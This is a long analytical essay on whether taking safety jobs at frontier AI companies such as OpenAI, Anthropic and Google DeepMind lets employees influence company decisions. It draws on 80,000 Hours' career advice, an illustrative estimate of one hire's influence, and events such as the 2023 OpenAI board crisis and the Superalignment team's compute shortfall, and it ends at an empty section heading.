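# Safety jobs at frontier AI companies as a way to influence company decisions

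## What the influence claim says and how to measure it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, started in 2021 by seven employees who left OpenAI after differences over safety; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. All three have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and all employ safety staff, whose stated job is to reduce serious harm from the company's own AI. Some of them research alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Others test new models for dangerous abilities, write the rules for releasing them, or protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

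80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began in 2011 as a project of two Oxford students, is a prominent source of advice on whether to take such a job. It publishes guides, advises people one to one and runs a selective job board. Since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into AI. Its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses this connection.

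People who worry about AI risk often hear that they can change a company's decisions by taking a safety job there. This influence claim covers decisions such as when to release a model, how long to test it first, how much computing power to give to safety research and what to tell governments. It holds for a given person to the extent that some of these decisions turn out differently because that person works there.

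### Three reasons for taking the job

Influence is only one of the reasons people give for taking these jobs. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons for listing roles at organisations that may do harm overall on its job board: the role may do a lot of good in itself, build skills for later, or offer a chance to improve the organisation. The influence claim concerns only the third reason. The first refers to direct safety work, meaning research, testing or security work that is useful even if it changes no management decision. The second is part of career capital, which includes skills, contacts, reputation and anything else a person takes from a job that helps them do more good afterwards.

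Evidence for one of these reasons has little bearing on the other two. A security engineer who keeps a hostile government from stealing a model has done something valuable without changing any executive's mind. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is overall. Conversely, someone might persuade a company to delay a launch without ever producing useful research.

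Direct work can go well even where safety staff have almost no say. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagines ten employees who fear misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) at a company that pays only lip service to the danger. They have little political capital, so they can introduce only measures that demand little of everyone else. The company keeps them because firing them would be more trouble. Shlegeris, who works on low-budget measures of this kind at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks such a group could still reduce the risk substantially. If he is right, that is a good argument for taking the job even with hardly any influence over management. A commenter on the piece with experience at Google objected that almost every useful measure disturbs other people's work. In that case even direct work often needs somebody's consent, which makes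 it harder to separate from influence as a reason for taking the job.

Career capital is the reason for taking a safety job that people most easily mistake for influence. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells employees of frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and supports this with three examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung led governance work there and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo did policy research there, then founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast. 80,000 Hours cites both for work they did after leaving, so their careers show what a person can do with experience from OpenAI, but not what either of them changed inside it. The third example is relevant to the influence claim. Current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's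 political activities and, by 80,000 Hours' account, drew clarifications and commitments from the company. But the account does not single out safety staff, and these commitments matter only once the company acts on them.

80,000 Hours' review of these jobs advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. The first version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023), was slightly more favorable, listing the possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance among the pros. The current summary omits this. Critics also distinguish influence from other ways of doing good. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, calls people who join in the hope of influencing a company "deluded", and recalls that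 early advice like that of 80,000 Hours was mainly about making technical discoveries.

### How an employee can change a decision

There are five main channels, and a job title guarantees none of them.

A decision right is formal authority to approve, delay or block something. For example, the head of safety has a decision right if a launch requires their signature, but not if they can only advise the chief executive, however senior they are. A decision right is useful only if nobody can easily overrule or replace its holder, and this condition is harder to meet than it looks. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. As 80,000 Hours recounts, Altman resumed control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board.

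Drafting company policy works more slowly. Safety staff may write much of a safety framework, the published policy in which a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Someone who writes a threshold today may settle a launch decision two years later without taking part in it, but only if the company has not rewritten the text by then and follows it even when doing so is against its commercial interests. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks within the following year. That is some evidence that a good draft spreads between companies, but the influence claim depends on whether any of the three then released a model later or differently than it otherwise would have.

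Most safety staff can usually influence decisions only through persuasion. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that persuading from inside has a shorter causal chain, because someone in the researcher's management line has the job of convincing the relevant people that the work matters for the safety of a future system. The essay adds that researchers cannot always rely on this. To persuade, an employee needs standing and access to the decision-maker while the decision is still open. 80,000 Hours guesses that criticism is usually far more powerful coming from a high performer, and that employees should therefore spend almost all their working time doing the job well. It also warns that bad arguments can backfire by making colleagues think the case for caution is weak, so a hire's influence through persuasion can be negative.

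Employees whose scarce skills make them hard to replace can bargain by threatening to leave, and they have more leverage when many threaten together. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent is a bottleneck for these companies. The employee revolt that brought Altman back is the clearest example of what a collective threat can do, but it complicates the influence claim because the employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive, not to slow anything down. Leverage serves safety only if the people the company cannot spare also care about the risk and are able to leave. 80,000 Hours therefore advises anyone who takes such a job to keep savings and friends outside the company.

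Public dissent takes the argument outside the company, to journalists, legislators, customers or future recruits. It can be an open letter, a report to a regulator or a resignation with published reasons. The employee needs to know something worth telling and be free to tell it, and the audience needs some way to make the company listen. Employees aren't always free to speak. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry.

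### Speaking up and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes leaving harder. Exit and voice affect each other. According to the encyclopedia.com entry on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a threat of exit can make an organisation more or less attentive to voice, depending on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects the interests of those in charge.

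A safety researcher's threat to resign carries weight only while it is both credible and conditional. If a manager is sure that the researcher will stay, or will leave, whatever the company decides, the threat gives the manager no reason to give way. Resigning may still do good, through public dissent or whatever the researcher does afterwards, but the researcher can no longer threaten to leave or object at the next meeting.

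Hirschman's original account fits these jobs imperfectly. In a later article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. For safety staff, both require sacrifices. Voice can hurt their chances of promotion. Exit can mean losing access to the most advanced models and giving up high pay that grows with length of service, which 80,000 Hours describes as "golden handcuffs".

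*Taking Voice Seriously*, a more recent challenge to how scholars have used Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members who can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but are less responsive when leaving is possible but hard. Safety staff seem to be in this middle group, although the paper is about politics and public services, so applying it to a technology company is an extrapolation. Some safety staff do leave, which means fewer remain to organise.

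### The arithmetic of one hire

Suppose some of these channels work. How much influence should a person considering a job expect to have? The quantity they need is marginal influence, the change in company decisions that one more hire causes, compared with the company hiring someone else or nobody. A rough estimate multiplies five numbers:

$$\text{decisions changed} = N \times c \times h \times w \times m$$

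Here *N* is the number of company decisions in some period that touch on risk. Safety staff contest a share *c* of these decisions, because they want something other than what management would otherwise do. They get a hearing on a share *h* of the contested decisions before the decision is final, and they win a share *w* of those hearings. The new hire's own contribution to the team's effect is *m*.

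The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them at any company.

| Step | Illustrative figure | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that touch on risk | 10 | 10 |
| Safety staff contest | 40% | 4 |
| They get a hearing | half | 2 |
| They win | a quarter | 0.5 |
| Contribution of one ordinary hire | 5% of the team's effect | 0.025 |
| Contribution of a team lead, instead | 50% of the team's effect | 0.25 |

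The team as a whole changes half a decision. If the ten decisions are one year's worth, the team changes one decision every two years, which is respectable for people without a veto. On average, the lead changes one every four years and the ordinary hire one every forty. Anyone who assumes that joining the team means changing decisions at the team's rate overstates the hire's influence twentyfold, at 0.5 decisions a year instead of 0.025. The same mistake only doubles the lead's figure, which is one reason why stories about the influence of senior people are a poor guide for juniors.

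Because the numbers multiply, the result is zero if any of them is zero. Even a brilliant advocate has no influence through argument if they have no access to the decision, or if they always get a hearing but always lose. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that companies might wall off their projects so that a safety team cannot see what other teams are doing. Another replied that poor information flow is normal in a fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. Either way *h* falls, and so does *c*, because people cannot contest a decision they have not heard about.

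Two of the numbers are especially easy to inflate. A win should count only if the company would otherwise have decided differently. If a company delays a launch because the product is not ready, safety staff who had asked for a delay did not cause it. The 5% contribution assumes that the job would otherwise go unfilled. If the company would have hired a runner-up who added 4%, the difference is 1%, and the marginal influence drops from 0.025 to 0.005. 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is some reason to think a person will do better than the next candidate, but also that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. That seems fair as advice, but it leaves *m* close to a guess.

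The other numbers are almost as uncertain. If each of the five could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction, so the hire's figure might lie anywhere from under 0.001 to 0.8. People who know these companies disagree even about simpler quantities, such as the share of computing power that safety researchers get. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, the starting point for ten safety researchers among a thousand was 1%. Shlegeris had pictured 3%, reasoning that some requests would be easy to justify to management, and a critic estimated perhaps 0.3%. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though computing power, unlike influence, can be checked in the company's records.

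The estimate also leaves things out, some of which support the influence claim. It treats every decision as equally important, when a 2.5% chance of changing one very important decision could be worth a whole career. It misses the proposals that managers never make because they expect the safety team to object. It also ignores the chance that an ordinary hire might later become the lead. These are reasons to weight the figures differently or add a term, but not to skip the last multiplication.

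Some people who argue for taking these jobs do that multiplication for the harms but not the benefits. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defended work that makes AI more capable by noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser judged the benefits to be much larger, including a better position from which to shape norms and organisational decisions, but did not divide those benefits by the number of other people trying to shape the same norms and decisions. 80,000 Hours is also wary of this kind of argument, but because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

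Marginal influence needs to be weighed against three downsides: speeding up AI development, lending the company credibility, and the gradual drift of an employee's views towards those of colleagues. These also need to be measured at the margin, but none of them depends on *h* or *w*, so all three can occur even if the employee never gets a hearing.

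## 2017 to 2023: a board seat, safety teams and career advice

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, tried to gain influence over OpenAI at board level. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Directors have formal power over company decisions from their first day, which most safety staff never get. Karnofsky didn't hold a safety job, but he was better placed than most people who do to influence the company from inside.

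Open Philanthropy (2017) thought the money itself would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

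Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years or so, OpenAI would quite likely matter far more to the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it wanted to be able to react to events rather than bet on one line of research. And it hoped that a close tie to a leading company would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it. The grant could have brought these last two benefits even if OpenAI's board had ignored Karnofsky completely, so only part of the case for it depended on influencing the company's decisions.

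OpenAI had originally asked only for money for safety research. The foundation responded with the larger proposal, so the board seat was part of the foundation's plan, not a perk OpenAI used to attract a donor. Hoffman (2017) questioned the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people suggested that the foundation wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that he could believe this only if he disbelieved the foundation's own account of the grant, which put the partnership first.

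People still argue about whether Open Philanthropy's money did harm. Defenders say that OpenAI would have existed without it and would probably just have gone back to investors a little before 2019, the year it set up a profit-making arm. Critics think OpenAI would have had to accept worse terms or move more slowly, and that a slower pace would have been better. Either way, an assessment of this route to influence should include the money, because OpenAI could spend it on building more capable AI. A person who takes a safety job gives labour instead.

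The influence of one vote depended on who else was on the board. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the membership from tax filings and archived web pages.

| Date | Directors | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 4 |
| February 2018 | 4 | 3 |
| End of 2020 | 8 | 5 |
| Late 2021 | 9 | 5 |
| November 2023 | 6 | 4 |

Karnofsky's vote formally counted most in February 2018, when Elon Musk left the board and OpenAI (2018) listed only four directors. But the other three, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, led OpenAI and could outvote him whenever they agreed. A lone director mostly has to persuade others, as safety staff do. The seat gives him the advantage of a hearing on whatever comes before the board, but it doesn't make him any more likely to win.

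The foundation planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years to check whether the board seat had changed anything. Its first question was whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did or to the foundation's own thinking. It does not seem to have published an answer. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a large part of the point had been to join OpenAI's early decision-making. He said this had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that went differently because of him. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force, while calling the question highly debatable.

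OpenAI continued its alignment research while he was a director, as he had hoped. It's hard to credit him for this, since OpenAI had asked for safety funding before he arrived and already employed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. According to one second-hand account, the seat led to good changes that confidentiality agreements keep secret. That could well be true, because directors can rarely publish what they said in a board meeting. Even so, the best-funded attempt at inside influence has no result that outsiders can check.

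### The employees who left and founded Anthropic

Karnofsky had unusually close ties to OpenAI's staff. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later joined OpenAI. Over the next three years Dario Amodei became research director and then vice president of research, and led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In late 2020 he, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left, and in 2021 they started Anthropic.

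The fullest account of the split is a Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima (2026) republished. Its reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Many of these sources have an interest in how the story is told, but the investigation is still a rare account of what happened when a very senior employee with strong views on safety tried to use several channels of influence.

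Amodei tried persuasion in 2017. An ethics and policy adviser he had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab might help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. Brockman took nearly the opposite lesson from it. He saw a possible way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments, starting with the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. The idea didn't last, but Amodei thought it was close to treason and considered quitting.

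Leverage worked better, at least at first. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had also made a promise to Brockman and Sutskever, giving the pair the power to remove Altman if they judged his performance poor. To Amodei, this seemed to conflict with what Altman had promised him. Amodei's threat to leave was credible and conditional, and it got him a concession, but he had no way to enforce it.

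Some of the dissenters also turned to the board. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report, based on three people familiar with the attempt, that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out and left when that failed. According to the Journal, Altman had accused the Amodeis months earlier of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Karnofsky was a director throughout this period. He was by then married to Daniela Amodei, which may have been a good reason for him to stand aside, and his part is not public. But the dissenters failed even though they could hardly have hoped for a director who knew them better.

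According to To Vima, Altman visited Amodei at home to try to keep him, but they did not reach a deal. Amodei insisted on answering to the board rather than to Altman, and he ruled out working with Brockman.

This may show that influence from inside had failed, but the evidence is unclear because a lot of the fighting had little to do with safety. Amodei had seniority, scarce skills, a record of success and access to everyone who mattered. Hardly any new hire will ever have so much, and he concluded that it wasn't enough. But according to To Vima, the two sides also quarrelled over who could work on the language models, who got credit for the company's charter and who was invited to meet Barack Obama. Amodei won some of these fights, and he kept Brockman off the language project. These wins show that he had power at OpenAI, but not that he could have used it to make the company more cautious,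 and the losses are just as hard to interpret.

On the other reading, leaving OpenAI was a way to gain influence. NDTV reports that Amodei said he wanted to pursue his own vision of how to develop AI. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that build products for the market with companies that study the dangers and opportunities of AI for the public good. He put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market. Becoming chief executive of Anthropic let him set such a mix, which he could only argue for at OpenAI.

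There is some evidence that the founders used this freedom. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper that Helen Toner co-wrote, praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic released Claude only after ChatGPT came out. Claude's release was therefore later than it would otherwise have been, because of who was in charge. But having left OpenAI, the founders could not delay its product, and they followed once it was out. They had also added another company to the race to build the most capable models, which Anthropic's critics consider the larger effect.

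Influence inside OpenAI may have failed, and leaving may also have been the better option. Neither reading gives much support to the influence claim as people usually put it to job seekers. The founders left OpenAI with skills, reputation and trusted colleagues, all of which are career capital. Following their example would mean joining a company to learn and then leaving, and very few people get to found the next one.

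Their exit also led Karnofsky to resign from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start a competitor. OpenAI had appointed Toner as a director that September (OpenAI, 2021). She worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her as his successor. A reader of Loeber's timeline pointed out that the foundation's arrangement had covered only three years. Karnofsky might have recommended Toner, but he could not have forced the board to accept her, and she had no right to pass the seat to anyone else.

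### The June 2023 career review

By 2023 ordinary applicants were asking whether they should join these companies, and in June 80,000 Hours published the first version of its review. Its author, Benjamin Hilton, called it a medium-depth investigation. It drew on two surveys of experts in the area and a deeper look at one or more of the main uncertainties.

For one of the surveys, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought would be best informed, knowing that their views varied, whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also make AI more capable or avoid them. Eleven replied, and it published their answers anonymously. This is a reasonable way to collect arguments but a poor way to find out how much influence employees have, because the question was about the harm a job might do. We also can't tell whether the people who didn't reply thought differently.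 The published method did not include examining actual decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic and asking who had changed them.

The review's overall recommendation on working at a leading lab was "it's complicated". It listed three advantages: many roles could reduce the risks from AI, the jobs were among the best ways to build career capital in the field, and employees might be able to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards. The drawbacks it listed were fierce competition for jobs, the risk of helping to develop harmful systems, and the stress of having to keep checking whether one's own role was harmful.

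In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed influence as a benefit without qualification in the summary, but was much more guarded further down. It said employees probably wouldn't influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or likely to become so. A good employee could still become part of the organisation's "conscience" and nudge its culture towards caution, and in a serious case could complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. For people early in their careers, it said, the job would probably have little effect on the world either way, and what they learned would matter more than what they did.

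The review's best argument for influence was that labs often had too few people to write and carry out good internal policies, for example on testing their models, or to work out what to ask governments for. If so, a new hire on a policy team might draft rules that nobody would otherwise have drafted, rather than take the place of an almost equally good candidate. That would make *m*, the hire's own contribution in the earlier arithmetic, unusually large. But the argument applies to only a handful of jobs, and the summary presented it as a benefit for everybody.

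80,000 Hours thought the stakes justified this trouble. A careful lab in the lead could share safety findings, warn the world about dangers in its own systems, lobby for useful laws and set an example for others, while a careless or unlucky one could speed up the race or even build a system that caused a catastrophe. The review described labs as walking a tightrope between success and caution. 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and declined to say which was doing best.

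On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that the choice of lab was surely a large part of the decision and urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated. The reply was that a confident view would be useful but 80,000 Hours didn't have one. I think the reader was right about the influence claim in particular, because an employee's chance of changing a company's decision depends heavily on who runs the company and how they treat dissent.

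The review also advised readers to avoid work that made it cheaper to train very large models, as well as marketing, commercial and fundraising roles, unless they felt very good about the lab as a whole. This warning left out many other jobs unrelated to safety, which Hilton defended in February 2024. He wrote that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason 80,000 Hours listed such roles on its job board. His position follows from the review's view of career capital, because an engineer on a product team may learn as much as one on a safety team. It has little to do with influence, since a product engineer has no part in safety decisions and can affect them mainly by voicing an opinion, as any other employee can.

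In May 2024 the review had a new title, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, but nearly the same text, with influence still among the benefits. (The larger rewrite came later that year.)

### The first safety frameworks

Events in the second half of 2023 made it look more likely that safety staff could influence company decisions. In July OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and set security and safety measures for each. Anthropic also pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the measures required for them, a pledge it dropped in February 2026.

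OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If 80,000 Hours is right that Anthropic's policy influenced the other two, that influence is the best evidence from the period that people who care about safety can change what frontier AI companies do, including companies they don't work for.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic having prompted other companies to write safety frameworks, but also with government pressure. Ahead of its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework appeared a few days before the next summit, in Seoul. Companies that expect governments to ask for a document have a reason to write one whatever their competitors do. They may well have written their frameworks because of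 government pressure and used Anthropic's as a template, in which case Anthropic mostly influenced what the frameworks contained.

Anthropic hasn't published a record of who drafted the first framework, so the part safety staff played is hard to establish. The line between staff and management is also blurred there, because the founders were themselves safety-minded researchers who had left OpenAI. They did not need to persuade a reluctant chief executive. Some of the thinking came from outside the company. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the nonprofit METR. ARC Evals started within a research centre that Christiano founded after he, too, left OpenAI. Anthropic and Christiano's former centre, two of the main contributors to the framework, were therefore both founded by people who had given up jobs at OpenAI. Christiano has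 since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Staff surely did much of the detailed work, and some still do. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy. He has therefore tried two of the channels himself, first as a voting director at OpenAI and then as an employee helping to write policy at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, so his experience there is weak evidence of what an ordinary hire could achieve.

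The frameworks gave safety staff a formal role in decisions, but usually not the final say. Under OpenAI's draft, a technical team would test models, and a safety advisory group would review the results and make recommendations. This guaranteed safety staff a hearing, which many employees never get. The company's leadership, under chief executive Sam Altman, would then decide, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI published the draft in December 2023, a month after the board fired Altman and he returned within days.

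### The board crisis of November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them. Willison notes that the remaining six had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should fill the empty seats. On 17 November, four of them (Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as its chairman.

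The four directors had exactly the majority they needed for the dismissal. They would have needed a fifth vote on the nine-member board of late 2021, and Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. He also criticises the four and thinks the board should have had more independent members. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of an AI governance centre with close ties to Open Philanthropy, and D'Angelo ran an AI chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI.

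In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that it was about slowing OpenAI down. The following year she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly withheld or misrepresented information. According to Fortune (2024), she also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after *Decoding Intentions* had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

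If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the board had no say in the most consequential product launch in the company's history. It had the legal right to delay the release but couldn't use it, because it didn't know the release was coming. In the terms of the earlier estimate, *h* was zero for that decision. A board seat guarantees a hearing only on what management brings to the board. A safety team has the same limit if its authority depends on other people telling it their plans.

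Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and then to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, for reasons that VentureBeat said remained unclear.

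The board had the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it gave way when staff threatened to leave en masse. It could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI was valuable largely because of its staff, and within days nearly all of them had said they might go. According to their letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. In principle, then, the directors could have held out. But they would have controlled a nearly empty company while its former staff carried on at Microsoft under the dismissed chief executive, which would have done little for safety.

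The threat of exit, in Hirschman's sense, was strong because the employees had very little to lose by leaving. Microsoft had jobs ready, the whole team could move together, and Altman would be there to lead them. Staying under the board looked likely to cost them money, because a planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was suddenly in doubt. A safety researcher who thinks about resigning in protest usually has more to lose by leaving than by staying, and has few colleagues to go with.

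The OpenAI employees who sided with the board were too few to prevail. Even if all 70 or so employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return had been safety staff, the signatories would have outnumbered them ten to one. This is a problem for the popular argument that safety-minded people can gradually fill a company until its leaders have to take them seriously. Employees can influence a company collectively, as the workforce did here when it decided the outcome. But one more safety hire would have been about 0.13% of that workforce, and the other employees had their own reasons for wanting Altman back.

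Some people who cared about safety were more hopeful, because they thought the board had held real power and used it badly. It accused Altman of not being consistently candid but gave employees no examples, so for days they heard almost nothing that might outweigh their loyalty to him and the value of their shares. A board that had first made its case to senior staff, or had a respected successor ready, might have kept enough employees on its side to survive. This view has some merit, since even a badly handled dismissal kept Altman off the board until March 2024. But it also means that at a company whose staff can walk out together, whoever has the formal right to make a decision still has to persuade them to accept it.

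## 2024: safety staff leave OpenAI and describe their influence

Six months after the board crisis, the two leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team resigned within days of each other. Some of their colleagues had already left, and more followed. Many of them explained why, which makes 2024 unusually useful for judging whether safety staff can influence company decisions. But these accounts come from people who chose to leave, and for part of that year OpenAI used contracts to discourage departing staff from criticising it.

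### The promise of computing power

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and run it on vast amounts of computing power, or compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

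Compute is a good test of influence because it is scarce, product teams also want it, and the company can measure it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team ten months after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that the team never got close to that share, according to all of the half a dozen people he cites who were familiar with its work. The team received far less through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

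Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him, but later reporting is consistent with his account. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

It's harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and the team got one or two in its first year.

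| Reading of the promise | Units due in the first year | Share of those units received |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20 | 5–10% |
| 5% a year for four years | 5 | 20–40% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, then the bulk | 1–2 | About all |

On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it dissolved the team. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, so the company could have counted other teams' alignment work toward the promise. The promise referred to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so keeping it would take a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grew. One commenter at the time wondered why people thought it was a big commitment, since 20% of the 2023 total might be quite little by 2027.

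The refusals are better evidence about influence than the wording is. The team argued for each refused request and got a hearing, but lost. In the earlier estimate's terms, *h* was high and *w* was close to zero, at least for compute. The public promise may have been a win for safety staff, but it gave them no way to make managers allocate the chips.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work, and the sources said no one else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's influence depended heavily on one co-founder, but if the other source is right, even a co-founder couldn't get the team what OpenAI had promised. Both accounts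 suggest that an ordinary hire would have little influence over such decisions.

The team still did some direct safety work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superhuman system. But its lack of influence over budgets left it short of compute, which held back its more ambitious research.

### The resignations of Sutskever and Leike

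Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts, which *OpenAI: Exodus* by Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society.

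Leike blamed both a lack of resources and the company's direction. As an executive and head of alignment, he could put his case to the people in charge, so his account describes someone who had access but lost the argument. Even so, he ended by telling those who stayed that he believed they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed.

In his farewell, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous," offered no criticism, and said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him.

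Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company had raised awareness of AI's risks, released GPT-4 safely and adopted its Preparedness Framework. They promised rigorous testing and said it would be fine if safety work delayed releases. They did not mention the 20%. Zvi thought the statement contained nothing new. That seems fair as far as Leike's complaints go, although employees can now quote the public acceptance of delays to management.

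OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people left on the team to other parts of its research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Spreading safety researchers around could increase their influence, because they would hear about plans earlier and work alongside the people building the models. But nobody of Leike's rank would then be responsible for defending their budget.

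Later that month OpenAI created a safety and security committee to make recommendations to the board. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a board committee with authority to delay releases. Leike and the others who resigned may have helped bring this about by leaving, but OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists and legislators. The committee's authority belongs to directors rather than to safety staff.

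### What other leavers said about their influence

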